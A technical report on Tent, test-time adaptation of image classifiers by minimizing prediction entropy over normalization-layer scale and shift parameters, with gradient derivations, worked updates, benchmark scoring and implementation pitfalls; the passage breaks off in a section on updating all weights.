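# Entropy minimization over normalization scale and shift parameters in fully test-time adaptation

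## A deployed model, shifted inputs and no labels

Fully test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to new data while the model is in use, using only the model and the unlabeled inputs it receives. Most research on it concerns image classifiers. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known method, also called Tent, which is short for "test entropy". The method changes a small set of numbers inside the network, the scale and shift parameters of its normalization layers, to make the predictions on incoming data more confident. It does not check whether those predictions are correct. It is not obvious that this should help, and research since 2020 has found many cases where it does and a fair number where it does damage.

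In this report, the source model is the trained model as deployed, before any adaptation. The test stream is the sequence of unlabeled inputs that reach the model, usually in batches.

Models need adapting because of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the inputs they receive in use and those in the training set. In hospital pathology, for example, a laboratory stains a slice of breast tissue, a scanner photographs it, and a classifier marks each small patch of the photograph as normal or tumor. A second hospital has a different scanner and staining routine, so the same kind of tissue produces different pixels. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, took a classifier trained on patches from one hospital and ran it on patches from two others. Almost exactly half the patches at both contained tumor. The classifier labeled 37.2%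 of the patches from one hospital as tumor but only 15.0% of those from the other, where it therefore missed at least seven in ten of the tumor patches.

Statisticians call this covariate shift. The distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, while the relation between input and label, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. Other things can shift too, such as class frequencies or the meaning of a label, but *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) reports that the large majority of test-time methods address covariate shift. Such shifts also tend to persist. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of dirt on a factory camera, which affects image after image, and a car in a sandstorm, which stays in it for a while. Past inputs therefore carry information about future ones, and adaptation depends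 on this.

### What the setting permits

Wang and colleagues give practical reasons why an operator may be unable to respond to a shift by labeling some of the new data and retraining. The model's distributor may withhold the training data because of privacy, profit or the data's size. For one object-recognition benchmark in Liang, Hu and Feng's *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020), the compressed training set took up about 7,900 megabytes and the trained model 173. Even an operator who has the training data may lack the computing power to process it again during inference. Labels for the new data arrive too late for the predictions, if they arrive at all.

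Several older settings relax some of these restrictions. In the table, $x$ stands for inputs, $y$ for labels, the superscript $s$ for source (training) data and $t$ for target (new) data.

| Setting | Data it needs | Loss it minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | source model; labeled target data | $L(x^t, y^t)$ |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | labeled source data; unlabeled target data | $L(x^s, y^s) + L(x^s, x^t)$ |
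| Test-time training | labeled source data during training; unlabeled target data at test time | $L(x^s, y^s) + L(x^s)$ in training, then $L(x^t)$ |
| Offline source-free adaptation | source model; the whole unlabeled target set | $L(x^t)$, usually several terms over many passes |
| Fully test-time adaptation | source model; unlabeled test stream | $L(x^t)$ |

Fine-tuning continues supervised training on the target data, so it requires target labels. Unsupervised domain adaptation works without target labels but requires the source data, because it trains on both data sets together, with an additional loss that typically makes the internal features of source and target inputs more similar.

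Test-time training comes closer to this setting. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) added a second output branch to the network. Alongside the main classification task, they trained this branch to recognize whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rotation task needs no human labels, so at test time they could keep minimizing its loss on each new image, updating the layers that both tasks share, and then classify the image with the updated layers. However, the second branch has to be planned before training, so the method doesn't help an operator who receives a finished classifier without one.

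Offline source-free adaptation adapts a source model without the source data. SHOT, by Liang, Hu and Feng, freezes the final classification layer and retrains the feature extractor on the full target set. Its loss has a term that makes each prediction confident, a term that spreads the predictions over the classes, and a term that fits the network to provisional labels obtained by clustering the target features. SHOT is the closest relative of Tent and can reach lower error, but it needs more computation and tuning. It also assumes that the target data have been collected before any predictions are needed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) divides the field by whether the test data come as a complete set, as isolated batches, or as a stream in which each batch passes once. Tent is naturally suited to a stream, but it can also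 run on a stored set.

### Normalization layers

Tent acts on a component that nearly all modern image classifiers contain. A network computes many feature maps, or channels, from an image, each recording how strongly some learned pattern is present at each position. A normalization layer rescales these values in two steps:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

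Here $x$ is one value in a channel, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer then multiplies the normalized value $\hat{x}$ by a scale $\gamma$ and adds a shift $\beta$. Each channel has its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

The mean and variance are normalization statistics, which the layer estimates by averaging over data, not by gradient descent. The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are affine parameters, which training learns by gradient descent together with the other weights. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) added them because normalization alone restricts what a layer can express. With $\gamma$ equal to the original standard deviation and $\beta$ equal to the original mean, the layer can undo its normalization if that works best for the task.

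Types of normalization differ in which values they average. Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy proposed, averages each channel over all positions in all images of the current batch. During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output at inference to depend only on the input, so they had the deployed network use fixed statistics estimated from the training data.

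Those fixed statistics no longer match the data after a shift. Suppose that a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on the training images, and that fog changes these to 5 and 2. Normalizing with the stored statistics then gives values with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, but the later layers learned to work with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Recomputing the statistics on the foggy images restores 0 and 1 without a gradient step. This report calls that statistics-only adaptation, and Tent includes it.

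Layer normalization does not have this problem, at least not in this form. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) computes the mean and variance from a single input, over all the units of a layer, in the same way during training and in use. *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) introduced a method for image networks that also treats each input separately but divides its channels into groups, 32 by default, with one mean and one variance per group. Neither method stores training statistics for Tent to replace, so in these networks Tent adapts only the learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for each channel.

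Only batch normalization makes one prediction depend on the other inputs in the batch, and this increases error when batches are small. Wu and He trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, with different numbers of images per processor. With batch normalization, the error on clean images was 23.6% at 32 images per processor and 34.7% at 2. With group normalization, it was 24.1% at both. These are training batch sizes, but the error rises because batch normalization estimates the mean and variance from too few images, and the same thing happens when a deployed model recomputes its statistics on a small test batch.

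### Prediction entropy

A classifier outputs a probability for each class. The prediction entropy of one input is the Shannon entropy of those probabilities:

$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_c p(\hat{y}_c)\log p(\hat{y}_c)$$

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With five classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. The probabilities 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.22, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 1.42. Minimizing entropy on the second input would normally raise the 0.4 and lower the combined probability of the other classes.

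Whether that is an improvement depends on the true class, which the formula does not contain. Liang, Hu and Feng use this same uncertain prediction to illustrate the danger. If the true class is the one with probability 0.3, lowering the entropy makes the model more confident in its error. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) states the general point as a lemma for two classes. Since $H(p) = H(1-p)$, two models that are equally confident but assign opposite labels have the same entropy, so the objective does not favor either one. Anything that favors the correct model must come from elsewhere, chiefly from what the source model already learned.

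Marginal entropy is the entropy of the class probabilities after averaging them over a batch. Suppose a model with five classes assigns each of five inputs probability 0.96 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others. If every input has a different favored class, the average is 0.2 per class and the marginal entropy is at its maximum of 1.61. If all five favor the same class, it is 0.22. The prediction entropy is 0.22 for every input in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. SHOT therefore includes a spreading term that rewards high marginal entropy, which Tent lacks.

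### Corruption benchmarks and their scores

Most of the evidence on Tent comes from artificially damaged photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall under four headings:

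- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Many of the corruptions imitate physical effects. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, for example, and frost forms on a cold lens. Each of the 15 types comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the 50,000 validation images. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same scheme to the 10,000 test images of two smaller data sets, with 10 and 100 classes. The corruptions are supposed to be used only for testing networks.

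The simplest score is plain error, the percentage of wrong predictions, averaged over corruptions and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich preferred mean corruption error (mCE), because some corruptions are harder than others. For each corruption $c$ they add up a model's errors $E_{s,c}$ over the severities $s$, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early and fragile network, and only then average:

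$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

AlexNet has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 100 by definition, and a worse network can score above 100. ResNet-50 has an error of 23.9% on clean images and an mCE of 76.7.

Papers print both mCE and plain error with a percent sign, so the two are easy to confuse. Schneider and colleagues report an mCE of 76.7 and an accuracy of 39.2% for their unadapted ResNet-50, which is a plain error of 60.8%. After they recomputed the batch statistics, mCE fell to 62.2 and accuracy rose to 49.3%, a plain error of 50.7%. Wang and colleagues report 49.9% plain error for their own version of the same procedure. Anyone who compared that with the 62.2 would see a gap of 12 points between two nearly identical results. In the figures of Schneider and colleagues, plain error is roughly 0.79 times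 mCE, which is good enough for a sanity check but not for comparing methods.

Differences in corruption severity can also make results misleading to compare. Wang and colleagues average over all five severities on ImageNet-C but use only the highest on the CIFAR sets, and Sun and colleagues use only the highest on ImageNet-C as well. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also warns that research groups have processed the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways.

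The comparison may also be unfair to unadapted models, because an adapted model draws on many images with the same corruption, whereas the original protocol judged each image in isolation. Schneider and colleagues argue that many real systems do encounter a series of images with the same corruption, and that benchmarks should report scores both with and without adaptation. That seems right, as long as readers don't take the difference as a gain in the source model's robustness.

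### From a training aid to the only loss

Entropy minimization is much older than Tent. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, used it to train classifiers when only some of the examples have labels. They maximized

$$C(\theta,\lambda) = L(\theta) - \lambda H_{\text{emp}}(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary log-likelihood on the labeled examples, $H_{\text{emp}}$ measures the entropy of the predictions on the unlabeled ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the latter. The idea rests on an assumption that classes form well-separated clusters. If they do, a good boundary runs through the sparse region between clusters, where few inputs lie and few predictions are uncertain.

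Grandvalet and Bengio also tested a case where the assumption fails, with data drawn from two clusters and the true class boundary running through the middle of each. Entropy minimization did no harm there, because cross-validation on the labeled examples drove $\lambda$ close to zero, which nearly removed the entropy term.

Wang and colleagues posted Tent as a preprint in June 2020 and published it at ICLR in 2021. They describe their contribution as using entropy "as the sole loss", so there is no labeled term and no $\lambda$ that labels could help to set. For each batch, Tent recomputes the normalization statistics and takes a gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the average prediction entropy, with every other weight frozen. In 2026, Nielen and colleagues still call entropy minimization the dominant objective for test-time adaptation.

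Wang and colleagues motivated this choice with two observations on CIFAR-100-C. Predictions with lower entropy are more often right, so certainty might stand in for supervision. Entropy also rises with the severity of corruption and with the loss computed from the true labels, so it can serve as a rough measure of shift when there are no labels.

Confident predictions are more often correct, and entropy rises with corruption, but both are correlations observed in a model that is not being adapted. They do not imply that making a prediction confident will make it correct, or that lowering entropy will reverse the effect of the corruption. The argument requires the source model's confidence to remain informative on the shifted inputs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists modest shifts and a reasonably calibrated source model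 as the conditions for entropy-based methods. In a calibrated model, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) question whether the link between confidence and correctness explains why entropy minimization improves accuracy. They adapted a model to noisy ImageNet images after removing every image it had initially classified correctly, and its accuracy on held-out images still rose by 10.50%, compared with 12.38% when they kept all the images.

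## One adaptation step in full

The update is simple enough to work out by hand, although researchers still disagree about why entropy minimization raises accuracy. Wang and colleagues set three requirements for the source model, all of which ordinary deep classifiers meet. The model must already have learned the task, since the test stream has no labels to learn from. It must output probabilities, so that their entropy can be measured, and it must be differentiable, so that gradient descent can find the update.

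### The algorithm

In the pseudocode below, the first block runs once and the second runs for every batch.

```
SETUP
freeze every weight in the model
turn off dropout and other training-time randomness
params = empty list
for each normalization layer:
    unfreeze its scale γ and shift β, and add them to params
    if it is a batch-normalization layer:
        discard the stored mean and variance
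        from now on, use the mean and variance of the current batch
optimizer = SGD or Adam over params

FOR EACH BATCH
logits = model(batch)
output the most probable class for each input
H = entropy of softmax(logits), one value per input
loss = average of H over the batch
compute the gradient of loss for params
params = params − rate × gradient     (as modified by the optimizer)
clear the gradients
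```

The network computes its batch statistics layer by layer during the forward pass. The second normalization layer computes its mean and variance from features that the first layer's γ and β have scaled and shifted, so updating γ and β in early layers also changes the statistics of later ones.

The model makes its predictions for each batch before the update, so the update affects only later batches. It classifies the first batch with the original γ and β and statistics computed from that batch, which is exactly statistics-only adaptation. One corruption of ImageNet-C at one severity fills 782 batches of up to 64 images, and no prediction uses the last update. Repeating the forward pass after each update would let every batch benefit from its own update, but it would take more computation. Wang and colleagues do not repeat it by default.

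That order makes sense only if an update helps inputs that were not used to compute it. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100-C by adapting on a separate, larger set of corrupted images and measuring error on the usual test images. Error was 34.2%, compared with 37.3% after adapting on the test images. When they cut the separate set to the same size as the test set, the two errors differed by less than 0.1 points. The affine parameters evidently adapt more to the corruption than to the particular images.

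### From entropy to the logits

The logits $z$ are the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_k} = p_c(\delta_{ck} - p_k)$$

Here $\delta_{ck}$ is 1 when $c = k$ and 0 otherwise. Applying the chain rule to $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_c (\log p_c + 1)\,p_c(\delta_{ck} - p_k) = -p_k(\log p_k + 1) + p_k\sum_c p_c(\log p_c + 1)$$

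The last sum equals $1 - H$, so two terms cancel and leave

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

Gradient descent raises the logit of every class whose probability exceeds $e^{-H}$ and lowers the others. The uncertain prediction from earlier, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, has an entropy of about 1.42 and a threshold of about 0.24, so descent raises the logits of both leading classes. If the logits could move freely, about 95% of the favorite's gain in probability would come from the three unlikely classes and the rest from the runner-up. The runner-up's logit starts to fall only later, once the favorite has pulled ahead and the threshold has risen above the runner-up's probability.

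*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that entropy minimization lowers the true class's score even when it is close to being the top prediction. The paper studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. In many of CLIP's errors on corrupted images, the true class scored only slightly below the class it chose. The criticism is right that entropy minimization eventually suppresses the true class in such cases, but the formula shows that the effect on a close second can be small at first.

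The same gradient can be written as a sum over pairs of classes, as in *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025):

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_l p_k p_l \log\frac{p_k}{p_l}$$

In each pair, descent raises the logit of the more probable class relative to the other. The top class is the more probable one in all of its pairs, so its logit always rises unless all the classes are tied. Each pair's contribution is weighted by the product $p_k p_l$, which is close to zero unless both classes have appreciable probability. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) derives a more general version, for predictions averaged over several views of an image, and checks it against automatic differentiation. The two agree to within $10^{-16}$, and a view that puts all its probability on one class contributes exactly zero.

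This is why predictions that are already certain produce almost no gradient. With two classes, the size of the gradient on either logit is $p(1-p)\,|\log\frac{p}{1-p}|$, where $p$ is the probability of the favored class:

| Probability of the favored class | Size of the gradient on each logit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.097 |
| 0.82 | 0.224 |
| 0.9 | 0.198 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 |

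The gradient is also zero at 0.5, where entropy is at its maximum and the two classes are equally likely. Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, locate the gradient's peak at about 0.82 and regard it as a weakness of the loss. As adaptation proceeds, most predictions move past the peak, and the less confident ones come to dominate the update although they are the least reliable. One alternative they propose is the loss $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the top class, whose gradient on the top logit is always $-1$. That loss has no lower bound, so something else must limit the growth of the logits. It also gives more influence to confident errors, which have little effect on the update under entropy minimization.

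### From the logits to scale and shift

Backpropagation carries the logit gradients back through the network to each normalization layer. Consider one channel, and write its output as $h = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta$, where $\hat{x}$ is the normalized value. Let $g_{i,s}$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ for image $i$ at position $s$. The channel uses the same γ and β for every image and position, so their gradients are sums:

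$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma} = \sum_{i,s} g_{i,s}\,\hat{x}_{i,s}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta} = \sum_{i,s} g_{i,s}$$

The loss $L$ is the average entropy over the batch, so each $g_{i,s}$ already contains a factor of one over the batch size.

Batch normalization makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch. Standard automatic differentiation accounts for this dependence, so $g_{i,s}$ includes image $i$'s effect on the predictions for the whole batch. An image with a completely certain prediction contributes nothing through its own entropy, but it can still contribute through the batch statistics.

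With layer normalization, an image's output doesn't depend on the other images in the batch, so the batch gradient splits into one part per image. *Ramen* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compute all the separate gradients in one backward pass. It gives each image its own copy of γ and β and sums the entropies instead of averaging them. The copies add little memory because these parameters make up less than 0.05% of the image encoder tested. The separate gradients are also useful for debugging, since they show which inputs are driving an update.

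### A worked update

Suppose that a network has a single channel feeding a classifier with three classes, and hold the normalization statistics fixed. The normalized input is $\hat{x} = 1$, and the layer starts at $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so $h = 1$. The class weights are $(1, 0, -1)$ and the class biases are $(1, 1, 1)$, which gives:

- logits: $(2, 1, 0)$
- probabilities: about $(0.665, 0.245, 0.090)$
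- entropy: $0.832$

The formula above gives logit gradients of $(-0.283, 0.141, 0.142)$. They add up to zero, as they always do, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Multiplying each by its class weight and adding gives the gradient for the channel output:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial h} = 1(-0.283) + 0(0.141) - 1(0.142) \approx -0.424$$

Since $\hat{x} = 1$, the gradients for γ and β are both $-0.424$. A plain gradient step with rate 0.1 subtracts 0.1 times each gradient:

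$$\gamma = 1 + 0.042 = 1.042, \qquad \beta = 0 + 0.042 = 0.042$$

The channel output is now 1.085. The probabilities become about $(0.689, 0.233, 0.079)$, and the entropy falls by 0.036 to 0.796. This matches the first-order estimate, which is the learning rate times the sum of the squared gradients, or $0.1 \times (0.424^2 + 0.424^2) \approx 0.036$.

The calculation used no label, so the step is the same whichever class is true. If the first class is true, the step helped, and the cross-entropy loss fell from 0.408 to 0.373. If the second class is true, the model became more confident in an error, and the loss rose from 1.408 to 1.458. Wang and colleagues observed both outcomes in practice, and they state in their conference slides that Tent sometimes lowers the entropy and raises the loss. Over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C, the change in entropy and the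 change in loss had a rank correlation of only 0.22.

A second input with $\hat{x} = -1$ makes the example more realistic, because the two inputs then have mean 0 and variance 1, as they would after batch normalization. The second input has logits $(0, 1, 2)$, so its most probable class is the third. The gradient for its channel output is $+0.424$, which contributes $-0.424$ to γ (after multiplication by $\hat{x} = -1$) and $+0.424$ to β. Averaged over the two inputs, the gradient is $-0.424$ for γ and zero for β. The same step now changes only the scale, to 1.042, and the entropy of each prediction falls to 0.814. A small shift in either direction would make one prediction more certain and the other less certain, but increasing the scale makes both more certain.

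Bao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for two classes and a single normalization layer just before the classifier. If the channels are uncorrelated, one entropy step increases the scale of channel $h$ in proportion to

$$(t_{1h} - t_{0h})^2 \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[p_0 p_1 \hat{x}_h^2\right]$$

where $t_{0h}$ and $t_{1h}$ are the weights of the two classes on that channel. The scale grows most where the classifier distinguishes the classes strongly and where the feature takes large values on uncertain inputs. The gradient for β nearly cancels if the predictions are balanced between the classes.

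This suggests how a step that uses no information about the labels can still correct some errors. In a network with one channel, scaling only makes the model more confident in the class it already favors. With many channels, the step changes the relative weight of each channel, which can change the predicted class. Whether the new prediction is correct depends on whether the amplified channels carry information about the class. Bao and colleagues point out that when a stream mixes several kinds of image, a channel may vary because of the kind of image, and the step can amplify that channel too.

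Sharing γ and β across a batch also restricts the update. Wang and colleagues note that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the most probable class. Optimizing shared parameters over a whole batch makes this solution harder to reach, but it does not rule out collapse.

### Published settings

Wang and colleagues mostly reused the settings from training the source model. They reduced the batch size to save memory and lowered the learning rate by the same factor.

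| Setting | ImageNet | Other data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | Adam |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.00025 | 0.001 |
| Updates per batch | 1 | 1 |

Every method also received the test images in the same shuffled order. The defaults in *conf.py*, the official code's configuration file, are those in the right-hand column, with no weight decay and no resetting between batches. If a user selects SGD, the default momentum is 0.9, with the Nesterov variant enabled, but the learning rate stays at 0.001, four times the published ImageNet value. These numbers are starting points, since the best rate depends on the model and the stream.

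Plain SGD at the ImageNet rate would change γ in the worked example by about 0.0001. The example uses a rate of 0.1, which is 400 times larger, to make the effect visible. Momentum of 0.9 eventually multiplies the step by about ten if successive gradients agree. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so its first step changes nearly every γ and β by about 0.001, however small the gradient. Confident predictions produce small gradients, so a stream of them slows SGD much more than it slows Adam.

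### Errors that do not stop the program

Several mistakes in implementing Tent produce no error message. The code runs and the entropy falls, but the method is no longer Tent.

The most likely mistake is leaving the model in evaluation mode, where deployed models normally run and the stored statistics stay in use. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Model shows different predictions after training without weight update*, γ and β still receive gradients in this mode. Adaptation therefore trains the affine parameters on top of outdated statistics, a variant that Wang and colleagues found to have higher error.

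Switching off the layer's `track_running_stats` flag does not reliably fix this. In PyTorch's source code, a layer in evaluation mode uses batch statistics only if its stored mean and variance are both empty. A public copy of the official *tent.py*, extended to group and layer normalization, turns off the flag and sets both stored values to `None`, so the layer uses batch statistics in both training and evaluation mode.

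The official implementation, *tent.py*, puts the entire model into training mode, which switches on any dropout the model contains. Dropout randomly zeroes some of the network's features, so the predictions become partly random. This doesn't affect a standard ResNet-50, which has no dropout, but it does affect many other networks. A user asked about it in the official repository's *Issues* in February 2023. The official statistics-only baseline, *norm.py*, switches only the batch-normalization layers to training mode. On a model with dropout, the two programs therefore differ in more than the entropy step, and comparing them is unfair to Tent. The remedy is to put the model in evaluation mode, clear the stored statistics, and remove the check in *tent.py* that requires training mode.

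Other errors are easier to describe:

| Error | Effect | What *tent.py* does |
|---|---|---|
| Writing `module.requires_grad = False`, then giving the optimizer all parameters | PyTorch ignores the line, and the optimizer updates every weight | Calls `requires_grad_(False)` and gives the optimizer only γ and β |
| Using AdamW with its default weight decay | The decay pulls every γ toward zero, even without an entropy gradient | Adds no decay under the defaults in *conf.py* |
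| Averaging the probabilities before taking the entropy | The loss becomes marginal entropy, and lowering it pushes the whole batch toward one class | Takes each entropy first, then averages |
| Passing probabilities to a function that expects logits | A second softmax flattens them: the worked example's 0.665 becomes 0.451 | Applies softmax once, to the logits |
| Searching only for two-dimensional batch normalization | One-dimensional and synchronized layers keep their original γ and β | Has this limitation |
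| Resetting the model but not the optimizer | Momentum from the old data distorts the first steps on the new data | Restores both |
| Resetting before each batch while taking one step | No prediction ever uses an update, so the result is statistics-only adaptation | Permits this combination |

When *tent.py* runs several steps per batch, it returns the predictions from the last forward pass, which comes before the last update. With ten steps, the predictions therefore reflect nine updates on the current batch.

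A few quick tests catch most of these errors. With the learning rate at zero, running the same batch twice should give identical outputs. If the outputs differ, dropout is active. They should also match the outputs of statistics-only adaptation. After one step with a nonzero learning rate, only γ and β should differ from the source model. Users can also run the official *Tent Example*, which compares the source model, statistics-only adaptation and Tent on CIFAR-10-C, starting from a network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images.

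Finally, after a small SGD step, a second forward pass on the same batch should give a lower average entropy. This check catches a sign error that a reader could copy from the Tent paper, whose update diagram shows $\gamma \leftarrow \gamma + \partial H/\partial\gamma$, and likewise for β. Minimizing entropy requires a minus sign, and the code subtracts. With the plus sign, the step in the first worked example would have raised the entropy from 0.832 to 0.868.

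## Choosing which parameters to update

Entropy has a gradient for every weight in the network, so the loss does not determine which parameters to update. Earlier work that used entropy during training, including Grandvalet and Bengio's, updated the whole model. Wang and colleagues restricted Tent's updates to the affine parameters γ and β because they expected updating more parameters to be unstable and inefficient at test time. These reasons are not equally well supported, and updating many more parameters worked better on at least one of their own benchmarks.

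### The case for the restriction

In fully test-time adaptation, the source model's weights are the only remaining record of the training data. An update that overwrites something useful may never be reversed, because the deployed model lacks the labeled examples that soon correct bad updates in ordinary training.

The best reason to update only the affine parameters γ and β seems to be that doing so overwrites very little of what the network learned in training. For example, a late convolution in ResNet-50 with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 2,359,296 weights, or 4,608 per filter, while the normalization layer after it has 1,024 affine parameters. Updating the weights can change the pattern that a filter detects, whereas updating γ and β can only strengthen, weaken or offset the filter's response.

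Wang and colleagues also point out that γ and β change each channel linearly, whereas a deep network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights. The output is still a nonlinear function of γ and β, however, because nonlinear functions and further layers follow. Batch normalization helps to contain the effect of updating them. In a plain stack of convolution, normalization and ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero), suppose that an update multiplies every γ and β in one layer by 1.1. The next convolution's outputs grow by 10%, and the next normalization layer divides that growth out, so only changes in the relative strength of channels remain. No later normalization layer corrects changes to the last one, and skip connections weaken the correction elsewhere.

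A third reason is that updating only a few parameters, shared by all inputs, leaves less room to fit noise. Consistent with this, the gains on CIFAR-100-C carried over to images that the update had not used. But ResNet-50 still has 53,120 affine parameters, or 830 for each image in Tent's usual ImageNet batch of 64, so the small learning rate and the single step per batch probably do as much to prevent overfitting as the parameter count does.

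Finally, the classifier stays fixed. Training it could lower entropy simply by enlarging its weights. In the earlier worked example, doubling the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) lowers the entropy from 0.832 to 0.441 without changing the predicted class. Freezing the classifier prevents the most direct way of reaching this useless solution, but a larger γ in the last normalization layer can still enlarge the logits.

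### Parameter counts and computing cost

ResNet-50 has 53 batch-normalization layers with 26,560 channels in total. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and relates them to each other through attention layers. It has two layer-normalization layers in each of its 12 blocks and one at the end, each with 768 channels.

| Model | Normalized channels | γ and β together | Share of all parameters |
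|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26,560 | 53,120 | 0.21% |
| ViT-B/16 | 25 × 768 = 19,200 | 38,400 | 0.04% |

Updating only the affine parameters, γ and β, mainly saves storage. At four bytes per number, a backup of these parameters for ResNet-50 takes about 0.2 megabytes, compared with about 102 for the whole model. Adam keeps two running averages for every trainable parameter, so the memory it needs shrinks in the same proportion. An operator can easily keep a separate γ and β for each camera or hospital.

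Freezing 99.8% of the parameters saves only about a third of the computation in each step. Backpropagation through a convolution computes the gradient for the layer's inputs, which is used to compute gradients in earlier layers, and the gradient for its weights. Each calculation takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Tent skips the weight gradient but must still compute the input gradient, because gradients have to reach ResNet-50's first normalization layer, which comes directly after its first convolution. A Tent step therefore takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, compared with three for a step that updates every weight. The program must also keep the normalized values $\hat{x}$ from every layer in memory, since the gradient for γ uses them.

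In *MixTTA*, Jung, Kim and Lee (2026) timed DeYO, a successor to Tent that also updates normalization parameters, on a vision transformer. Increasing the trainable parameters by a third, from 27,648 to 36,864, lengthened the run over 50,000 images from 477 to 481 seconds.

### What scale and shift can express

γ and β make up a small share of a network's parameters. To test how much they can influence what the network computes, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze every other weight at its random initial value and trained only γ and β, using labels.

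A residual network with 110 layers has about 8,300 scale and shift parameters, 0.48% of its total. Training only these gave 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.3% for full training and 10% for guessing. A network with 866 layers reached 82%. On ImageNet, the true class was among ResNet-50's five most probable classes for 17% of images, and a 200-layer network raised that to 32%, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

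As a control, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights in each channel instead of γ and β. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 points lower, and top-five accuracy on ImageNet never exceeded 4%. On the CIFAR-10 networks, matching the two affine parameters took between 8 and 16 ordinary weights per channel. Part of the explanation is that γ can switch a channel off. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the trained γ values were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, compared with 4% after ordinary training. Setting those values to zero did not affect accuracy.

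Frankle and colleagues trained with labels for many epochs, whereas Tent takes small steps from values that already work. Their experiment still shows that the restriction leaves the model a lot of freedom. If choosing and weighting random features can produce a fairly accurate classifier, reweighting good features can plausibly repair a damaged one. But updating so few parameters does not rule out collapse, in which the model assigns nearly all inputs to one or a few classes, because a large enough β near the end of the network can favor the same class on every input.

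### Updating everything, or only the last layer

Wang and colleagues tried two other choices of parameters. Updating all the weights never improved on the source model. Updating only the last layer reduced error at first, but further optimization increased it. They don't give error rates for either finding.

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, reached a different conclusion about full updates. They adapted ResNet-50 with robust pseudo-labeling, a close relative of entropy minimization. It treats the model's most probable class $i$ as the label and minimizes

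$$\ell = \frac{1 - p_i^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

which is less sensitive to wrong labels than the usual cross-entropy loss. The test images came from four ImageNet-C corruptions outside the standard 15: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, saturation and spatter.

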